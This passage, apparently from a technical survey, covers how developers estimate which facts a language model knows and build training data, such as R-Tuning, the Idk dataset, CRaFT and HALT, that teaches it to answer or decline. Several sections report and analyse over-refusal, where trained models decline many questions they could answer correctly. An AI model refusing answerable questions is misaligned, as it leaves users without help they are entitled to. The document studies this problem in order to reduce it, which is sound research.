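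Calderon and colleagues estimate that fully testing one frontier model costs about $500, or 23 cents a fact, with ten questions per fact. At that rate, testing 20 claims in each of 10,000 biographies would cost about $47,000. Using fewer questions and samples would lower the cost but make the labels less reliable.

### Agreement between samples

Without a reference answer, a developer can still check whether the samples agree. The usual method groups answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, and then computes the semantic entropy:

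H = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over all groups c,

where p_c is the share of samples in group c. If all ten samples say that Korvin died in 1952, H is 0. If they split evenly between five different years, H is log 5, or about 1.6, and the model is probably guessing.

Low entropy shows only that the model's probabilities are concentrated on one answer, which may be false. Agreement among samples can still give a fair estimate of the error rate over many questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that, with answers grouped by meaning, nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, even models with a billion parameters or fewer. A developer who keeps a thousand answers that each appear in 95 per cent of a calibrated model's samples should expect about 50 to be false, but cannot tell from the samples which ones.

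Post-training and step-by-step reasoning can both break this calibration. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident, meaning their answers were right more often than the agreement between samples suggested.

### Asking the model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* was the first large test of whether models can judge their own knowledge. It used models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In one method, the model answered a question and then labelled its answer true or false. The probability it gave to "true", called P(True), served as its confidence. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 per cent without solved examples in the prompt, but twenty examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own samples for comparison also helped, though less for code and mathematical solutions than for short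 answers. With this help, the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall.

The other method predicts, before the model generates anything, whether it can answer a question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added an output to the model and trained the model to predict the label. The predicted probability of "I know" is called P(IK).

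AUROC is a common measure of such predictions. Here it is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher prediction than one it can't, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. P(IK) scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on completing stories. Training on all four tasks raised the Python score to 0.88 and the story score to 0.85, so a developer should train the predictor on every kind of claim the data will contain.

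P(IK) could measure how hard a question is for models in general rather than what this model knows. To check, the researchers compared two models of the same size that they had pre-trained on different data. On questions that only model A could answer, A's average P(IK) was 46 per cent and B's was 41 per cent. On questions that only B could answer, B's was 48 per cent and A's was 41 per cent. Part of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but the gaps are small, and general difficulty probably accounts for most of the rest.

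Confidence is also less trustworthy after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions and responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points. Developers who rely on a model's confidence should therefore get it from the base model where possible.

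### Token probabilities and internal activations

A cheaper signal is the probability that the model gives to an answer a with tokens a_1 to a_n:

P(a | q) = P(a_1 | q) × P(a_2 | q, a_1) × ... × P(a_n | q, a_1, ..., a_(n−1))

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens takes a single run of the model, but it penalises long answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35. Taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, corrects for length and gives 0.9 again. Neither version accounts for paraphrases, which split the probability of one answer between wordings such as "NYC" and "New York City".

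A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while producing its output. Probes take little compute to run, but they require access to those vectors and, for training, a set of questions with known answers.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with token probabilities and P(True) on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They paired every correct answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. For example, if a question has two correct wordings and ten wrong answers, there are 20 pairs, and ranking 15 correctly gives a score of 0.75. Measured knowledge was on average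 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best of the other methods. The difference was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama.

For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The model may well hold these facts in some form, but by the 3/n rule it would state them less than 0.3 per cent of the time, so it cannot reliably generate them. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising and recalling. Models did worse on reversed questions, such as the one about Oasis's first gig, but the difference mostly disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice.

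P(True), probes and multiple-choice questions all test recognition, so they tend to give higher estimates of what a model can reliably generate than sampling does. Developers should check these signals against sampled answers before using them to decide what to keep in the training targets.

### Wrong answers that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well these methods catch errors that the model repeats in every sample. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 were all wrong and meant the same thing. They tested four instruction-tuned models on trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for telling wrong answers from right ones.

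| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy had to fail here because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. The other methods also got worse, which is more informative. Probes held up best, but their scores on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when Tan and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other.

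Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A second model can help detect these self-consistent errors because models tend to make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 per cent of the time. Combining probes on the two models' hidden states improved detection, though it still missed some errors. These models date from 2024, and newer ones trained on similar text might share more mistakes.

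### Borderline questions

Every method is least certain near the boundary, so one option is to leave borderline questions out of the training data. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, did this with a probe. They first had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and labelled each question known or unknown by whether the answer was correct. Then they trained a linear probe to separate the two groups using x, the hidden state at the last token of the question. The probe's dividing surface is the set of points where w · x + b = 0, and a question's distance from it is

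d = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. An and colleagues applied the probe to the remaining TriviaQA questions and kept the 25 per cent that were farthest from the surface. They fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer to questions on the known side and "I don't know" to the rest. A second version used the hidden state after the model's answer instead.

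The probe was much worse near the surface. When An and colleagues sorted the questions into ten equal groups by distance, the probe's AUROC in the nearest group was below 0.6.

They calculated two F1 scores for each trained model, one for answering questions it originally got right and one for declining those it originally got wrong, and took their harmonic mean. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, multiplied by 100, on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that they did not train on.

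| Questions used for training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, labelled by one answer each | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Ten samples, all right or all wrong | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Question probe, farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Question probe, middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Question probe, nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Answer probe, farthest quarter | 75.6 | 60.0 |

Dropping the borderline questions clearly helped, but the case for using a probe to find them is weaker. An and colleagues conclude that filtering by ten samples is inferior to their method, but sampling scored only 1.4 to 1.6 points below the question probe and matched or beat the answer probe. The probe's practical advantage is that it needs only one run of the model for each new question. Keeping too little data hurt performance, and the TriviaQA score fell to 68.1 when only the farthest 6 per cent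 was kept.

The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that facts the model recalls unreliably make the best training examples. But that experiment measured only how many questions the model answered correctly, while An and colleagues also gave credit for declining to answer. Training on questions the model answers unreliably may improve its recall without teaching it well when to decline. Their study covers only short answers and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same filter would help with biographies.

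### How the boundary moves

A label is valid only for the conditions of the test. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between formal and conversational versions of their questions and found no significant difference. Rewording can still change whether a model gets a single fact right, as with the polar bear and the Arctic fox, but the overall success rate stays the same if the model gains as many facts as it loses. The direction of the question made a clearer difference. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded when asked in the order of the original text, and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. A developer who is testing claims for a biography should therefore name the person and ask for the year, because the biography will present them in that order.

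Models can recall many more facts when they reason before answering. GPT-5 knew 62 per cent of the facts without reasoning, and 84 per cent either with or without it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20 points on facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages and 11 on those from the most-read, so allowing reasoning matters most for obscure biographies.

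Base models may not benefit in the same way. Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma 3 models, which lack this training, to reason step by step. All but the smallest became more likely to get a fact right at least once but less likely to get it right consistently. A developer who tests a model with reasoning and then trains it to answer directly will label too many facts as known.

Training also changes which questions a model can answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the questions it already answered most accurately and confidently, then tested it again. Among exam questions where the correct option started with a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69 per cent. Any rise counted, so the share that became known is presumably smaller. Still, a developer who had labelled all of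 these questions "I don't know" would teach the model to decline some that it had just become able to answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore do this short fine-tuning run first and drop any unknown question on which the model improves.

A model can also lose facts during training, as PaLM 2-S did while memorising new ones. Labels therefore apply only to the checkpoint they were made for, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. Before reusing them on a later checkpoint, a developer can retest a few hundred facts and relabel the whole set if many of those labels have changed.

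### Choosing a threshold

Wherever the developer draws the line, some labels will be wrong, so the threshold should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false claim, L the cost of losing a true one, and p the probability that the model gets the claim right. Keeping the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and removing it costs pL, so it is worth keeping when

p > F / (F + L)

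If a false claim is three times as bad as a missing true one, the threshold is 0.75. If it is nine times as bad, as a wrong drug dose might be, the threshold is 0.9. The same rule gives the 60 per cent threshold for guessing under Kang and colleagues' rewards.

The developer can only estimate p. If all values of p are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after k correct answers in n samples is (k + 1) / (n + 2). With ten samples, a threshold of 0.75 requires eight correct answers and a threshold of 0.9 requires all ten. No result from ten samples can meet a threshold of 0.95, which takes at least 18 correct answers in a row. The formula overestimates p when the model doesn't know most of the facts, because more of the high scores are then due to luck. The developer can correct for this by drawing new samples for some of the facts at each score and using the success rate in the new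 samples as the estimate.

An and colleagues' results favour two thresholds for short questions. The developer trains the model to answer questions above the upper threshold and decline those below the lower one, and leaves the questions in between out of training. This is harder to do with a claim inside a biography, because leaving the claim out of the text already treats it as unknown. The choice of threshold also depends on how the developer will train the model. Unknown facts did little damage to PaLM 2-S when training stopped early, whereas Qwen 2.5-1.5B lost most of its weakly known facts when trained only on its safest ones. For a short training run, the developer can therefore set a lower threshold than the harm of a false claim alone would suggest.

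## Building data that teaches a model to answer or decline

The simplest way to turn such estimates into training data is to label each question as a whole. This method, called refusal-aware tuning, pairs questions the model can answer correctly with answers, and the rest with refusals or expressions of doubt. Models trained this way give far fewer wrong answers, but they also decline many questions they could have answered.

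### From sampled answers to training targets

The developer starts with questions and reference answers, and samples perhaps ten answers to each question from the model. A string match or a second model marks each sample right or wrong, and the fraction marked right is the question's sample accuracy. If that accuracy is at or above a threshold the developer picks, the question's training target is the reference answer or one of the model's own correct samples; otherwise it is a refusal. The developer then adjusts how many answers and refusals the set contains and runs ordinary SFT on it.

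Here are ten questions with invented accuracies, labelled at two thresholds.

| Question | Correct samples | Target at 0.5 | Target at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 of 10 | Answer | Answer |
| Who wrote *Dracula*? | 10 of 10 | Answer | Answer |
| What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | 9 of 10 | Answer | Refusal |
| Which river flows through Turin? | 8 of 10 | Answer | Refusal |
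| Who composed the music for *Peer Gynt*? | 6 of 10 | Answer | Refusal |
| When did the Suez Canal open? | 5 of 10 | Answer | Refusal |
| Who won the first Tour de France? | 3 of 10 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Who won the second Nobel Prize in Literature? | 1 of 10 | Refusal | Refusal |
| When was Edla Korvin born? | 0 of 10 | Refusal | Refusal |
| When did Edla Korvin die? | 0 of 10 | Refusal | Refusal |

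The lower threshold produces six answer labels and four refusal labels, and the higher one produces two answer labels and eight refusal labels. Suppose the trained model followed these labels exactly and was as accurate as before on the questions it still answered. At 0.5 it would give 4.8 correct answers and 1.2 wrong ones on average. At 1.0 it would give two correct answers and no wrong ones, so raising the threshold would avoid 1.2 errors but lose 2.8 correct answers.

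A set with four refusals for every answer also lets the model do well in training by refusing nearly everything. The developer can balance the set by keeping only two of the eight refusals, but a random pick could easily include the question about the river in Turin, which the model usually gets right. Keeping the two questions about Korvin instead leaves only clear cases in the set. An and colleagues similarly threw out borderline questions.

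### Three early datasets

Three groups published data of this kind within about three months, in *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Cheng, Sun and colleagues called theirs the Idk dataset, for "I don't know". All three groups worked with models that are now several generations old.

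| Work | When a question counts as known | Target if known | Target if unknown | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's single answer is correct | Reference answer, then "I am sure" | Reference answer, then "I am unsure" | LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion parameters |
| Yang and colleagues | The share of correct samples reaches a threshold | One of the model's correct answers, in some versions with a stated confidence | An apology for not being able to answer | Llama 2 Chat |
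| Cheng and colleagues | All ten samples are correct | One of the model's correct answers | A statement that the question is beyond its knowledge | Llama 2 Chat, 7 to 70 billion parameters |

R-Tuning still trains the model on answers it doesn't know, but adds a statement that it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues preferred this to training on refusals because refusals discard good reference answers, and because a model that both answers and states its doubt lets users choose their own confidence cut-off. They measured the result by average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and is higher when correct answers come first. On MMLU exam questions, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 out of 100 with R-Tuning, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On factual questions from the ParaRel dataset, the gain was only 0.4 points. For LLaMA-7B on ParaRel topics absent from training, R-Tuning scored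 74.6, below the 78.1 from ordinary fine-tuning.

They also tried labelling questions without checking the answers. They ranked the questions by the entropy of ten sampled answers and marked the more uncertain half "unsure". LLaMA-13B's score rose by one point on ParaRel and fell by about three on MMLU, so disagreement between samples was a reasonable substitute for correctness here.

Another version replaced the unknown answers with refusals. LLaMA-13B then answered 44 per cent of the ParaRel questions and got 87 per cent of those right, whereas after ordinary fine-tuning it answered every question and got 67 per cent right. The refusals therefore cut wrong answers from 33 to 6 per cent of all questions, but they also cut correct answers from 67 to 38 per cent.

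Zhang and colleagues also reported that the R-Tuned LLaMA-13B refused 96 per cent of questions with a false premise, such as why mice can catch cats, against 6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. This result is impressive only if the model still answered sensible questions normally. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reran R-Tuning on Llama 3.2-3B, and the resulting model expressed doubt on all the questions about invented concepts, but also on 94 per cent of the answerable questions asked alongside them.

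*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in Llama 3.1 8B trained with a refusing version of the method. On Natural Questions, wrong answers fell from 60 per cent with ordinary SFT to 18 per cent, and correct ones fell from 40 to 25 per cent. On multiple-choice science questions, a format it hadn't trained on, the model declined 88 per cent of the time and got 10 per cent right, down from 82 per cent before any of this training.

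In one version, Yang and colleagues avoided the threshold by turning each of the ten samples into its own training example, keeping the correct answers and replacing the wrong ones with refusals. A question the model gets right nine times out of ten contributes nine answers and one refusal. The loss is lowest when the model refuses each question with a probability equal to its old error rate on that question, so the data teaches the model both whether it knows an answer and how well. This version also makes the training set ten times larger.

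Cheng and colleagues, who published the fullest breakdown, counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. By that test, Llama 2 7B knew 45 per cent of their TriviaQA test questions. After SFT on the Idk dataset, it declined 84 per cent of the unknown questions, but also 43 per cent of the known ones. It got 28.6 per cent of all questions right and 6 per cent wrong. The original model, when told to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, got more questions right (37.4 per cent) but declined far fewer of the unknown ones.

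They added correct answers and justified refusals into a "truthful rate", which rose from 66.9 per cent with the instruction alone to 74.8 with SFT. This measure favours caution. On Natural Questions, 75.4 per cent of questions were unknown by the same strict test, so a model that refused every question would have scored 75.4 per cent. None of the six methods they tried got above 72.3 there. They also found that a higher threshold makes the model more truthful, but it also counts more refusals as justified, which may explain part of the gain.

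One of the six methods lets the user set how cautious the model is. Cheng and colleagues combined ten datasets, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and an eleventh in which every target was a refusal. They stated a confidence level in each prompt, using lower levels for data with more refusals. The trained model answered more or fewer questions depending on the stated level, and did about as well at each level as models trained only for that level.

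### Probing with the pre-training text

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar step in Meta's post-training of Llama 3, called "knowledge probing". Meta took passages from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write factual questions about them. It then sampled the model's answers without the passage and had Llama 3 judge whether each answer was informative and whether it was correct according to the passage. When the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Meta used a refusal written by Llama 3 as the training target.

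Because the questions come from text the model has seen, a wrong answer often means the model failed to retain or recall the fact. Meta's rule for refusals is also much more lenient than that of Cheng and colleagues. If a model sometimes gets the tungsten question wrong, the Idk dataset would pair the question with a refusal, but Meta's would not. The pre-training passages can contain errors, so Meta also collected a small amount of separately labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

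### Why the trained models decline too much

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the labels. One is between questions that look almost the same to the model. They took the hidden state for each question and looked for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97 in which one question had an answer as its target and the other had a refusal:

conflict rate = refusal examples with such a near-twin / all refusal examples

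The rate was substantial for various combinations of model and dataset. This is unsurprising, because accuracy varies continuously and a threshold splits it into two classes. A model is practically as reliable on a question it gets right in four samples out of ten as on one it gets right in five, but a threshold of 0.5 gives the two questions opposite targets. A label based on a single answer is even noisier. If the model recalls each of two facts 60 per cent of the time, there is a 48 per cent chance that it gets one right and the other wrong, which gives them opposite labels.

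Conflicting labels could in principle make a model guess too much or refuse too much, but they favour refusal because refusals all use much the same words. Suppose the model can't tell ten questions apart, and six are labelled with six different answers while four are labelled with the same refusal. The loss-minimising model matches these frequencies, giving each answer a probability of 10 per cent and the refusal 40 per cent. With greedy decoding, it declines all ten questions, including the six labelled as known. A real model can partly distinguish the questions, so its bias towards refusal should be weaker.

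The other conflict develops during training, as the model becomes able to answer questions whose targets are still refusals. These questions become harder for the model to tell apart from the ones it is trained to answer, so more pairs of similar questions have opposite labels. Gao and colleagues object to labels fixed in advance for the same reason, and instead re-estimate what the model knows throughout RL.

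### Removing the conflicts

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, is a way of choosing which examples to train on. For open-ended questions it works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each question. Record the correctness (the share that match the reference) and the certainty (the average similarity between the answers).
2. As a trial run, briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions it answers most correctly and certainly, then measure again.
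3. Put questions at or above the correctness threshold in the "answer" pool. Put a question below it in the "refusal" pool only if its correctness fell in the trial run.
4. Keep the most certain questions from the answer pool and the least certain from the refusal pool, and train the original model on those.

The two groups overlapped much less after selection by certainty, and Zhu and colleagues report better overall performance than with labels based on correctness alone. But if a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, its correctness is zero and its certainty is high, so CRaFT will tend to leave that question out. The training data then contains few refusals for questions the model consistently gets wrong. Meta's rule, by contrast, produces refusals for these questions.

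*GRAIT* (2025) uses gradients, which describe how each training example would change the model's weights, to match the examples to what the model knows, on the premise that gradients show this better than the model's outputs do. The paper reports that this method produces fewer hallucinations than earlier refusal-aware methods while limiting over-refusal. Filtering of this sort may bring modest gains on newer models, as it did when An and colleagues dropped borderline questions for Qwen3-8B.

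### Replacing the hard label with a score

A developer can also keep every question and vary how strongly the model trains on it. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* calls this knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. For each question, the base model gives five answers, each after a different set of three solved examples, and a second model grades them. If k is the share of correct answers, the example's loss gets the weight

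w = (5k + 1) / 6

A question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, one it gets right three times out of five has 0.67, and one it never gets right has 0.17. The target is the reference answer, and the developer adds a special "I don't know" token after it if the model never gets the question right. The trained model therefore answers even when it is unsure, and adds the token to flag its uncertainty.

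The experiments compared this with R-Tuning on Llama 3.2-3B, using general questions from HaluEval, medical exam questions from MedQA and science questions from SciQ. A good flag appears on wrong answers and stays off correct ones. Comparing just one of these rates is misleading, because a model can catch more errors by flagging more of everything. A standard way to separate the two effects is

d′ = z(share of wrong answers flagged) − z(share of correct answers flagged)

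where z turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the flags are no better than chance. If a model only becomes freer with its flags, d′ stays about the same. The last column of the table is calculated from the two published rates.

| Questions | Method | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% | 1.2 |
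| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 11% | 56% | 1.4 |
| MedQA | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% | 0.6 |
| MedQA | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | 51% | 0.8 |
| SciQ | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% | 0.8 |
| SciQ | Knowledge-weighted | 4% | 22% | 1.0 |

The new method flags far fewer correct answers, but much of this is because it flags fewer answers overall. On SciQ it misses 78 per cent of the errors. Its higher d′ shows that it distinguishes errors from correct answers somewhat better, probably because its labels are based on five failures, which are much better evidence of ignorance than one.

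The weights seem to make the model flag fewer answers without making it much better at separating wrong answers from correct ones. Another experiment trained Qwen 2.5-3B on the same labels with equal weights. The published rates for HaluEval imply that the weights cut flags on correct answers from 16 to 7 per cent, but also cut flags on wrong answers from 64 to about 40 per cent. On all three datasets, d′ was nearly the same with and without the weights. The drop in flagging makes sense because every training example with a flag has the lowest weight. For Llama 3.2-3B on HaluEval, these examples are 48 per cent of the training set but only about 19 per cent of the total weight. A developer might get a similar effect by removing some of them.

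Weighted training without flags raised average accuracy on Llama 3.2-3B to 39.2 per cent, compared with 38.0 per cent for ordinary SFT. Adding the flags lowered it to 37.0 per cent. Replacing the whole answer with the flag reduced correct answers much more. On HaluEval, the model then answered 21 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 30 per cent when the flag came after the answer. However, putting the flag after the answer means that users see many wrong answers with a warning attached, and some may ignore it.

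### Using one model's labels for another

Testing every question on every new model takes a lot of compute, which reusing a dataset would avoid. Cheng and colleagues tried this by training Llama 2 7B on refusal data built for Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B, two models of about the same size. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, with d′ calculated from the rates of declining unknown and known questions.

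| Labels built for | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | Truthful rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 84% | 74.8% | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 92% | 69.0% | 1.1 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 81% | 97% | 61.9% | 1.0 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a developer has to build the data for the specific model being trained. Llama 2 clearly did worse when trained on labels borrowed from other models, and with Baichuan's labels it scored below the 66.9 per cent it got from an instruction alone. But the borrowed sets also contained more refusals, and most of the drop seems to come from Llama 2 declining more questions overall. It was only slightly worse at telling the questions it knew from those it didn't. That fits Anthropic's earlier finding that a model's predictions of what it knows mostly reflect how hard a question is for models in general.

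A fairer test would give all three datasets the same share of refusals. If the differences in d′ were still small, a developer with a tight budget could reuse old labels for the clearest cases and retest only the other questions. Labels from a weaker model would still be a poor choice for training a stronger one, because many of the refusals would be for questions the stronger model can answer.

### Questions about pictures

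Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to models that answer questions about images. Such a model may answer wrongly because it misperceives the image, not because it lacks the knowledge, so they had a stronger model discard unclear images and questions that needed only simple perception. They sampled ten answers to each remaining question and counted it as known if at least seven were right. From these questions they built a training set of 20,000 examples, about 60 per cent known and 40 per cent unknown.

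Song and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model from 2023. Without any instruction about declining, SFT raised its justified refusals from 1.8 to 32.7 per cent of all questions, but cut its correct answers from 45.8 to 34.4 per cent. They also trained it on pairs of responses that ranked an answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. One version of this training, ORPO, kept correct answers at 45.9 per cent but raised justified refusals to only 14.1 per cent. Unlike SFT, which only shows the model what to imitate, the pairs explicitly mark a needless refusal as the worse response.

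## Building data for long answers from the model's own output

Labelling whole questions works badly for long answers, because few long answers are entirely right. If a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each claim in a ten-claim biography right, only 35 per cent of its biographies will be free of errors. Replacing the other 65 per cent with refusals discards text that is mostly true. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* labels the parts of an answer instead.

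### From draft to target

HALT requires a base model, a dataset of prompts with reference answers, and an evaluator that can judge a fragment when it has the reference to compare it with. The developer builds each target in four steps:

1. Pick four other prompts at random from the dataset and use them, with their reference answers, as few-shot examples while the base model drafts an answer to the new prompt.
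2. Split this draft into fragments.
3. Have the evaluator judge the fragments against the reference.
4. Remove whatever is wrong and use the rest as the target in ordinary SFT.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried this on four subjects and had to adapt the splitting to each. For mathematics, simple rules gave poor results, so they used a large model instead.

| Subject | Prompts | How they split the draft | What an error removes |
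|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People picked at random from Wikipedia | A model trained to extract facts turns the text into single claims | That claim only |
| Mathematics | Competition problems from the MATH dataset | Llama-3-405B divides it at natural breaks | That step and everything after it |
| Medicine | Questions from five specialties in MedExQA | At full stops | That sentence and everything after it |
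| Code | Introductory problems from APPS | Line by line | That line and everything after it |

Llama-3-405B, the largest model in the Llama 3 family, was also the evaluator. For biographies, it checked each claim separately against the person's whole Wikipedia article and labelled it true or false. For the other subjects, it compared the numbered fragments with a worked reference solution to find the first mistake. Its judgements were off by an average of 0.27 to 1.14 fragments per answer, depending on the subject.

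### Separate claims and chains of reasoning

HALT treats the claims in a biography as independent, since a wrong birthplace doesn't make the date of death wrong, and deletes only the false ones from the training target. If none of the claims is true, HALT replaces the whole target with "Unsure from here".

The steps of a mathematical solution build on earlier ones, so HALT counts everything after the first error as wrong. It replaces the error and everything after it with a single "Unsure from here".

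In one of the paper's examples, the question is what fraction of a rectangle's area a triangle takes up if both have a base of 8 and a height of 5. The evaluated answer gives the formula for the triangle's area and calculates that area as 20 and the rectangle's as 40. It then gives the fraction as "20 square units". Only the first three lines are correct, so the target would keep them and end with "Unsure from here". After training on many such targets, the model should stop at about the point where its reasoning tends to fail.

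Stopping there also scores better than carrying on. Suppose a full solution has three steps and the model can do two. If it stops after two, its correctness is 1, its completeness is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.80. If it adds a wrong third step, its correctness, completeness and F1 are all 2/3.

But a user who stops reading at the rectangle's area still doesn't know the fraction. These scores weight every step equally, so stating the formula for a triangle's area earns as much as giving the final answer. The problem is worse in code, because half a program is rarely useful. Franzmeyer and colleagues scored programs by having the evaluator compare their lines with a reference solution, and didn't run the programs. A high correctness score on code therefore means that the lines a program contains look right, not that the program works.

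HALT chooses between deleting and cutting according to the subject, but many answers don't fit that division neatly. For example, it treats medical answers as chains and cuts them at the first error, though the sentences of a medical explanation can often stand alone. If five such sentences each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, deleting the false ones keeps four on average, whereas cutting at the first error keeps 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵, or about 2.7, and so loses about a third of the true sentences. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest addressing this with dependency graphs, which would record the earlier fragments that each fragment relies on.

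Splitting biographies into claims also turns the targets into lists of short sentences that each repeat the person's name. The list for Daniel the Stylite includes "Saint Daniel the Stylite was a Christian saint". A language model could turn the lists back into prose, but Franzmeyer and colleagues kept the lists because single claims are easier to score.

### Choosing one draft out of five

A single draft is a noisy guide to what a model can do, so HALT samples several and lets the developer choose how good a draft to build on. The developer sorts N drafts from the lowest share of correct fragments to the highest and uses the one in position

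n* = ⌈αN⌉

where α is a number between 0 and 1, and the brackets mean rounding up. A low α selects a poor draft. Less of it survives the filtering, so the trained model learns to say less. Franzmeyer and colleagues sampled five drafts per prompt and used values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

For chains of reasoning, this sets a threshold on how often the model must get a step right. If the drafts are equally long, the draft in position n* reaches a given step without error only when at least N − n* + 1 of the drafts do. With five drafts and α = 0.4, n* = 2, so a step enters the target only if at least four drafts reach it without error. The table shows how often this happens for steps of varying difficulty, assuming the drafts are independent.

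| Draft used | Drafts that must reach the step | Model reaches it 30% of the time | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 17% | 59% |
| Second least accurate | 4 of 5 | 3% | 19% | 53% | 92% |
| Middle | 3 of 5 | 16% | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| Second most accurate | 2 of 5 | 47% | 81% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Most accurate | 1 of 5 | 83% | 97% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

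It is unclear which of these rows the experiments used. By the formula, the three values of α select the second, third and fourth least accurate drafts. But Franzmeyer and colleagues write that in their experiments they chose the most, second most or third most accurate draft and discarded the other two. A likely explanation is that their code numbers the drafts from zero, as many programming languages do. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are then the third, fourth and fifth least accurate drafts, which matches the description. Anyone repeating the work would have to settle this. At the least cautious setting, a step that the model reaches 30 per cent of the time would get into 47 per cent of the targets if the drafts are numbered from one, and 83 per cent if they are numbered from zero.

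They discarded the two worst drafts because training on them could bring both correctness and completeness close to zero. One would expect this if many of those drafts contain nothing right. If a model gets the first step of a solution right in 60 per cent of its drafts, all five drafts will have it right only 8 per cent of the time, so 92 per cent of the targets built from the least accurate draft would consist only of "Unsure from here". For the second least accurate draft, the figure would still be 66 per cent. Kang and colleagues' argument about blind guesses then applies, and the model learns to open with the marker whenever a problem looks at all hard.

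### Why the rule suits biographies less well

The paper's targets for Daniel the Stylite get longer as α rises. At 0.4 the target has one claim, that he died on 11 December 493. At 0.6 it adds that he was born around 409 and was a Christian saint, and at 0.8 it also gives the day the Eastern Orthodox Church commemorates him. The targets for the triangle problem also get longer. The target stops after the triangle's area at 0.4 and after the rectangle's area at 0.6, and at 0.8 it is a complete solution.

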